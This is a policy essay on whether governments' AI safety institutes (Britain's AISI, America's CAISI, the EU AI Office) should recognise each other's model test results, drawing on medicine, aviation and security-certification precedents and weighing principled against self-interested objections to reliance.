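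Recognition generally stops at level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by Germany's information-security agency, BSI. Governments narrowed recognition after 14 years of experience with the 2000 arrangement, which went up to level 4. The current arrangement also covers certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", a document in which experts from several countries set out the threats and tests for one type of product.

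The limit seems to be low mainly because deeper evaluations are harder to compare. They depend more on the evaluators' skill and on what confidential material the company shows them. Two good laboratories could evaluate the same firewall at level 4 but spend their time on different parts of it, and a foreign government that saw only the certificates would not know. A shared list of tests gives less depth but makes it much easier to know what a pass means.

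Smaller groups of countries have gone further. SOG-IS (2010), an agreement between European agencies, let countries recognize each other's findings at higher levels in some technical fields, such as smart cards, where they had worked closely together.

Another European agreement covers quicker evaluations, in which testers have a fixed amount of time. According to ANSSI's *MRA of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates issued under a Fixed-time Certification Process*, participants still use national criteria and methods, which they promise to improve along common lines. They started recognising each other's certificates without waiting to finish that work.

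#### The exemption for national security

Under the Common Criteria arrangement, governments also kept the right to refuse a foreign certificate if they want to use the product to protect classified information, but "in respect of that application only". For example, the United States can insist on its own tests for a firewall that guards Pentagon secrets, but it should accept a French certificate if a civilian agency wants to buy the same firewall.

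The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the American certification scheme, so a highly secretive agency already takes part in mutual recognition for ordinary uses. A similar exemption would suit AI. The NSA could test a model itself before the armed forces put it on a classified network, and still accept AISI's findings about the public version.

### Models that change within months

In all three fields, regulators examine something fairly stable. A factory changes slowly, Boeing needs approval to change a certified design, and a security certificate covers one version of a product.

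AI tests meet this condition better for a model's abilities than for its safeguards. A developer can identify the exact weights that a government tested, and the result continues to apply to those weights, although better elicitation may later show that it was too low. The filters around the model usually run on the developer's servers, and the developer can change them overnight, so a British finding that they work could be out of date before officials in Brussels read it.

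Each model's short life is a bigger problem. The FAA took almost a decade to review the 737 MAX 7 (FAA, 2026). OpenAI's models mastered Zero Energy within months. If governments negotiated over each model's results, they would often finish after its successor was on sale.

The medicines agreement avoids this problem because the FDA approves inspectorates rather than individual factories. Once it had approved the French inspectorate, it could accept reports on factories built after the approval. So the speed of AI development is a good reason to assess the testers in advance rather than repeat all their tests. The assessments would need frequent updates, though, because an institute that was good at testing chatbots in 2024 may be bad at testing agents now.

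Frequent small releases also create a risk like the one with the 737 MAX, which was the fourth generation of a 1960s design. The rules allowed Boeing to keep some older systems under older standards, and over the generations the aircraft came to depend more on the sensors that failed. AI testers who are short of time will be tempted to examine only what the developer describes as new. They should sometimes repeat old tests, in case a small change has affected something that used to be safe.

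### Methods that are still unsettled

Agreed standards are the condition that AI testing is furthest from meeting. Medicine inspectors on both sides of the Atlantic follow very similar rules. But the Network's one common guide for AI testing covers only automated tests, and NIST's guidance on novice trials is still a draft.

But regulators in the other fields did not need identical methods. The medicines agreement explicitly allows different procedures, as long as the inspections give each side adequate information, and the fixed-time security agreement also allowed for differences.

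AI institutes could follow the Common Criteria and recognise only the tests that two competent teams would run in much the same way. A cyber range might qualify soon, if the institutes agreed on the number of attempts, the budget and the tools. A search for ways round a model's safeguards would not qualify, because the result depends too much on who is searching. Novice trials are in between, since governments would first have to agree on who counts as a novice and what counts as a workable protocol.

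### Audits of the testers

No government appears to have audited another's AI institute the way the FDA audited European inspectorates. The Network's joint tests compare scores but don't cover how an institute trains its staff, chooses its tests or handles pressure from a company, so they don't replace an audit. An audit would be fairly cheap, since only a few government bodies test frontier models in depth. CAISI could send two people to London to watch a novice trial and read the records of earlier ones.

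The FDA's criteria would need some changes to apply to AI testing. Under the agency's guidance, a capable regulator must have the legal authority to inspect and the tools to protect the public from bad products. Of AISI, CAISI and the AI Office, only the AI Office has both.

These powers matter less if a partner only wants facts. But an institute without them can test only what companies agree to provide, so the auditors should ask what the companies refused to provide. The FDA's other criteria would transfer easily, including adequate resources, trained staff and good handling of conflicts of interest. AISI and CAISI would face awkward questions about conflicts of interest because they depend on the companies they test.

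The auditors would also need to see confidential material. American medicines law is a useful model because it lets the FDA share some trade secrets with a partner without the company's consent, once the partner has shown that it can protect them. AI institutes get much of their information through voluntary agreements, so they could write a similar clause into future agreements. A company might refuse, but a government would then find it harder to cite its partner's secrecy as the reason for not relying on that partner's results.

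### The right to test again

The FDA can trust a French report because it can still inspect the factory itself. A government can likewise examine an open-weight model itself, but it may be unable to get access to a closed one, as Britain was in September.

The European Union can rely on another government's tests with less risk than Britain can, because its AI Office has a stronger legal right to test models. If the Office relied on a British test and later had doubts, it could test the model itself, at least after the model has gone on sale.

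Governments also need staff who can use this right. After years of relying on the FAA, EASA still had engineers and test pilots who could review the 737 MAX. If the AI Office left all its biology testing to AISI, it would soon have nobody who could recognise a doubtful result, let alone run a new trial.

AI testers may also have less time to correct a mistake. Regulators kept the MAX grounded while EASA reviewed it. A company can likewise switch off a closed model during a new test, but an open-weight model stays in circulation. A government that relies on a partner's result for an open-weight model should therefore repeat a small sample of the tests soon after release, without waiting for a reason to doubt the result.

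## Which objections are principled and which serve the institution

Nearly every government that tests AI models also uses evidence from the companies that make them. None seems to have based a decision about a model solely on another government's test.

| Tester | Legal basis | Harms it looks for | Outside evidence it already uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | AI Act. It may test models, and can demand access to those on the European market | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation, threats to fundamental rights | Companies' own evaluations, contractors' work, alerts from its scientific panel |
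| US: CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and Communist Party narratives in Chinese models | Public benchmarks, AISI's share of joint tests |
| US: NSA and other agencies | Executive Order 14409. Developers take part voluntarily | Hacking | Not public for AI. For ordinary security products, foreign certificates |
| UK: AISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Biological weapons, hacking, weak safeguards | Developers' risk ratings, a security firm's help with test design |
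| China: internet regulator | Binding rules for public AI services | Political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial violations | Assessments by the company or an evaluator it hires |
| Smaller Network members | No known duty to repeat a partner's test | Failures in local languages, fraud, data leaks | Partners' test runs, for research only |

Governments have good reasons to use companies' evidence. Companies know their models best, some laws require them to report, and officials can ask them follow-up questions.

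### What each objection justifies

An objection is more likely to be principled if it is based on a duty or a harm, the government also applies it to other outside evidence, the government would drop it under some condition, and it is limited to the step it concerns.

The objection that the law requires a government to run its own tests is the easiest to check, and it justifies very little separate testing. The AI Office needs its own evaluation only before the Commission orders a company to reduce a systemic risk, and AISI and CAISI have no comparable duty. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that only authorised government bodies may run certain national-security tests, but that rule doesn't necessarily stop an ally from using the results.

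Secrecy protects against real harms. Thurnherr adds that even a leaked result can help a rival by pointing it towards research it hadn't thought promising, so a headline figure can do harm too. Still, the American government is prepared to let selected companies use powerful models early, and the objection based on secrecy should no longer apply once a patch is out or a cleared partner can read the tasks.

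The argument that countries face different threats is strong for China's content test or Kenya's mobile-payment fraud, but weak for biology. It helps to check whether the government's own test differs from existing ones. If officials say their country faces special threats but then run a standard set of hacking tasks in English, those threats were probably not why they wanted their own test.

Britain's experience in September shows that depending on a partner can do harm. But Washington can't take back a result that London already has, so the risk of losing future results is a reason to keep a testing team ready, but not to repeat a test whose results a partner has already shared.

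Distrust of a partner's independence is currently the hardest objection to dismiss, at least for American results. CAISI has paused most of its public reports, and its staff are moving closer to the White House. NIST says CAISI's agreements with developers are also meant to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". That is a legitimate interest, but a foreign official may wonder how it affects what CAISI tests.

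Even so, a government that accepts OpenAI's tests of OpenAI's models can hardly reject CAISI's tests just because CAISI has an interest in the outcome. Political pressure can more easily change which results an institute publishes than how often a model broke into a test network. So a suspicious partner should ask for all the results and logs, and for a list of the tests the institute committed to in advance. With these, it would have much less reason to repeat the tests.

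### The case that institutions protect themselves

If AISI accepted every American test result on models' hacking abilities, it would save money, but the Treasury might ask why it still employed a hacking team. Its best researchers might leave for more interesting work, and ministers would have less to show at the next summit. AISI's managers could sincerely believe in their own tests and still be aware of these consequences.

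Testing may also become an industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a British government estimate that the country's AI assurance sector, which checks AI systems for customers, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. They expect some critical infrastructure to need "sovereign assurance" from domestic firms, and think AISI's free testing software, Inspect, could give British firms a distinct advantage. Security may justify requiring a domestic tester for a power station, but the requirement would also protect British testing firms from foreign competition.

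Access to models can bring influence over developers. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the American government for testing commercial AI. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this themselves. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, describes the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Even so, testing a model first gives a government a chance to influence who gets it next, and it would lose that chance if it waited for a British report.

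Some results also help domestic companies. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in a joint test by Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% for hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. An American salesman could use those figures to argue that Kimi is inferior, while a safety official could find them mildly reassuring, since a model that is bad at hacking is less dangerous. Because AISI took part, CAISI is less likely to have biased the result.

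The House Homeland Security Committee also combines safety with commercial aims. The first group of recommendations in its report on the risks of Chinese models is headed "Build the American Alternative".

#### What research on other agencies found

Busuioc's *Friend or Foe* compares how national authorities worked with two European Union agencies: Europol, which supports police forces, and Frontex, which coordinates border guards. Neither agency could force the authorities to cooperate. Police forces were reluctant to give Europol information, and a 2008 House of Lords report cited an estimate that up to 80% of exchanges between pairs of countries bypassed its formal systems. Border guards were much more willing to work with Frontex.

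Busuioc attributes much of the difference to reputation. Police officers earn credit for solving cases, and they feared that Europol would solve them first. Frontex helped border guards do their job better and didn't threaten their distinctive role. The article draws on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed in 1989 that agencies look for tasks nobody else performs and are wary of joint ventures.

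If AI institutes behave the same way, we would expect AISI to share Inspect freely, because its reputation grows with every institute that adopts the software. We would expect it to be more reluctant to leave the search for flaws in safeguards to CAISI, because companies credit AISI by name for the flaws it finds. We would expect Kenya's institute to welcome joint work, since nobody else is likely to write its fraud tasks. The institutes' actions so far fit these predictions fairly well.

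It also fits the sincere explanation, because software for testing models is usually safe to share, while results on an unreleased model may not be. Busuioc's evidence is also limited. The article covers only two agencies, and many of the interviewees who described the police as competitive worked for Europol, which had reason to blame the police.

Another motive is fear of blame. An institute that relied on a partner and missed a danger would have to explain why it hadn't tested the model itself. If it ran the same test and missed the same danger, it could at least say it had tried. A minister might therefore want a second test even when it would be useless.

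### How to tell the motives apart

Finke (2020), in *Turf wars in government administration*, suggests a way to tell principled objections from those that serve the institution. He studied how European Commission departments work together on policy proposals, and reasoned that managers who care about good policy will cooperate efficiently, while those who compete for territory will waste resources.

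The tests that institutes choose to repeat can help show whether their objections are principled. Officials who worry about mistakes should mostly repeat tests with uncertain methods or serious consequences. Officials who are protecting their institute's role will also repeat tests that attract attention, even when no plausible result would change their advice. An institute could help outsiders judge its motives by recording beforehand what it would do if its result differed from its partner's.

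It would also help to see what happens when a partner meets the stated condition. Suppose CAISI says it would accept a British novice trial if it received the raw counts and a secure briefing on the tasks. If AISI provides both and CAISI then adds another condition, that could be an honest afterthought, but probably not if it happens three times.

A finance ministry could check whether the institute is objecting to protect its budget by promising that it will keep the money and posts for any test it drops. If the institute then withdraws its objection, the budget was probably a large part of the reason. The ministry would give up the savings for a year or two, but the staff could do work that nobody else is doing.

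An objection can be right even if the motive behind it is selfish. The motive is a reason to ask for evidence, and sometimes the evidence is good. AISI, for example, had an institutional interest in testing GPT-5 before its release, and it found real flaws.

Those who favour relying on partners' results have interests too. Developers want fewer tests, finance ministries want smaller budgets, and small institutes want results they can't afford to produce.

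### When a second test is worth having

Some duplication is useful because it exposes mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes the political scientist Martin Landau, who argued in 1969 that in an organisation with the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". A second test would catch fewer mistakes the more it had in common with the first.

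Suppose each tester misses a given flaw with probability m, and that their misses have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one tester's miss makes the other's no more likely, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss a flaw is:

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first part is the chance that both would miss it by coincidence, and the rest comes from the blind spots they share. If each tester misses 30% of flaws, the two together miss:

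- 9% if r = 0
- 19.5% if r = 0.5
- 30% if r = 1, in which case the second test adds nothing

Imagine a model with ten serious flaws, of which the first tester finds seven. On average, a second tester would find about two of the other three if r = 0, about one if r = 0.5 and none if r = 1.

A worse second tester can be the better choice. If the first tester misses 30% of flaws, a second who misses 40%, independently of the first, reduces the share that both miss to 12%. A second tester who also misses 30%, but mostly the same flaws (r = 0.8), reduces it only to 25.8%.

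Nobody seems to have measured r for government testers. It is probably high when institutes use the same tasks and software. Several national institutes already use Inspect, so a fault in it could make them all miss the same thing. But repeating tests does catch local mistakes, as it did with Singapore's low maths score.

Political pressure can also cause testers to miss things or keep quiet about them. The White House can influence both CAISI and the NSA but has less control over AISI. That is a reason to have a foreign agency run the second test rather than another American one, provided it can get access to the model.

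The formula leaves out false alarms. If each tester wrongly reports a danger 10% of the time, independently of the other, a government that acts on either report will face a false alarm 19% of the time. The formula also treats the testers' effort as fixed. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose how hard to work. Two institutes might each search less carefully because each expects the other to find what it misses.

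#### Delay and the cost to developers

If the Network's ten members tested a model one after another and each took two weeks, they would need 20 weeks, and a newer model might have surpassed this one before they finished. Most of these governments can't delay a release, so their results would arrive too late to influence it.

If the institutes all tested at the same time, the developer would have to give ten teams secure access, answer their questions and perhaps prepare a version of the model without safeguards. Thurnherr warns that companies may also face conflicting expectations from different institutes, which takes effort away from safety work.

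The benefit of each additional tester also shrinks quickly. If each tester misses 30% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, a second tester cuts the share missed by everyone to 9%, and a third cuts it to 2.7%. A third tester may still be worthwhile for a very dangerous flaw, but a tenth is hard to justify.

A near-copy of a test causes the developer almost as much trouble as a different test, but it finds far fewer of the flaws the first test missed. The second test reduces the share of missed flaws by 2.1 percentage points at r = 0.9 and by 16.8 points, eight times as much, at r = 0.2. A government with time for only one more test should therefore change something important, such as the method or the language, and check its partner's original work by reading the logs.

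### Proposals for partial reliance

#### Dividing the work by risk

Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, propose that AISI and the AI Office agree on who evaluates which systems. AISI might lead research on new methods and frontier abilities, and the AI Office might work on standard methods and how to use them in regulation. They think AISI's tests for chemical and biological risks could help both the AI Office and companies that must show they comply with the AI Act.

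Britain and Canada took a small step in this direction on 13 October 2026, when they renewed their AI security partnership two days after the first report that the American hold had ended. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Coordination could mean that each country tests something different, or only that they test the same thing at the same time.

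The best objection to dividing the work is that a specialist's mistakes affect everyone who relies on it. If only AISI tests for biological risks and it misses 30% of the flaws, its partners will miss them too. A partner could reduce this danger by using some of the resources it saves to run a small test of a different kind.

#### Sharing methods but judging separately

The Network's members have mostly chosen to share methods, so each institute can follow the common guidance but still run its own tests and draw its own conclusions. This is politically easy because no institute has to give up a task, and Busuioc's findings suggest that agencies cooperate more readily on those terms.

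If institutes share a test method but don't rely on each other's results, each still has to run the test, and they are more likely to all miss the same flaws. Thurnherr also warns that a strategy or research agenda is harder to correct once several institutes have received it. Shared methods do make results easier to compare, so they are most useful if the institutes then use each other's results.

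#### Recognising measurements of risk

Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues also suggest that Britain and the EU align how they measure risk, so that each can recognise the other's measurements but still decide how much risk to accept. For example, both might accept that a model raises novices' success at a task from 10% to 30%. Britain could consider that tolerable and the EU could demand stronger safeguards, but neither would need to repeat the trial. The brief also lists mutual recognition of evaluation results as an option.

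This proposal would remove the most repetition, but a government that accepts the 30% also accepts AISI's decisions about who counted as a novice and what counted as success. The brief lists its ideas in a table for policymakers and others to develop, and doesn't work out how to handle this problem. It also recommends that more than one institution interpret the results when the methods are uncertain.

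Part of the problem could be solved fairly easily. AISI could let cleared EU experts mark a sample of the novices' answers by their own standard. Marking 50 answers takes far less time than recruiting and supervising a hundred novices. If the experts reached much the same score, the EU could use the result with more confidence, and if they didn't, both sides would know what they disagreed about.

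#### Auditing the testers

Most proposals to check testers have concerned private ones. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues want consistent ways to accredit evaluation developers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain's national accreditation service to certify testing firms. Governments could apply similar checks to their own institutes, as medicine regulators did to factory inspectorates.

An audit can go out of date as quickly as a test. A foreign auditor who approved CAISI in March 2026 would have seen it lose two directors, pause most of its public reports and begin moving senior staff to the White House before the end of the year. These changes don't prove that its measurements got worse, but a partner would want to know about them. A recognition agreement could require each institute to tell its partners promptly about changes to its leadership, reporting lines or publication rules.
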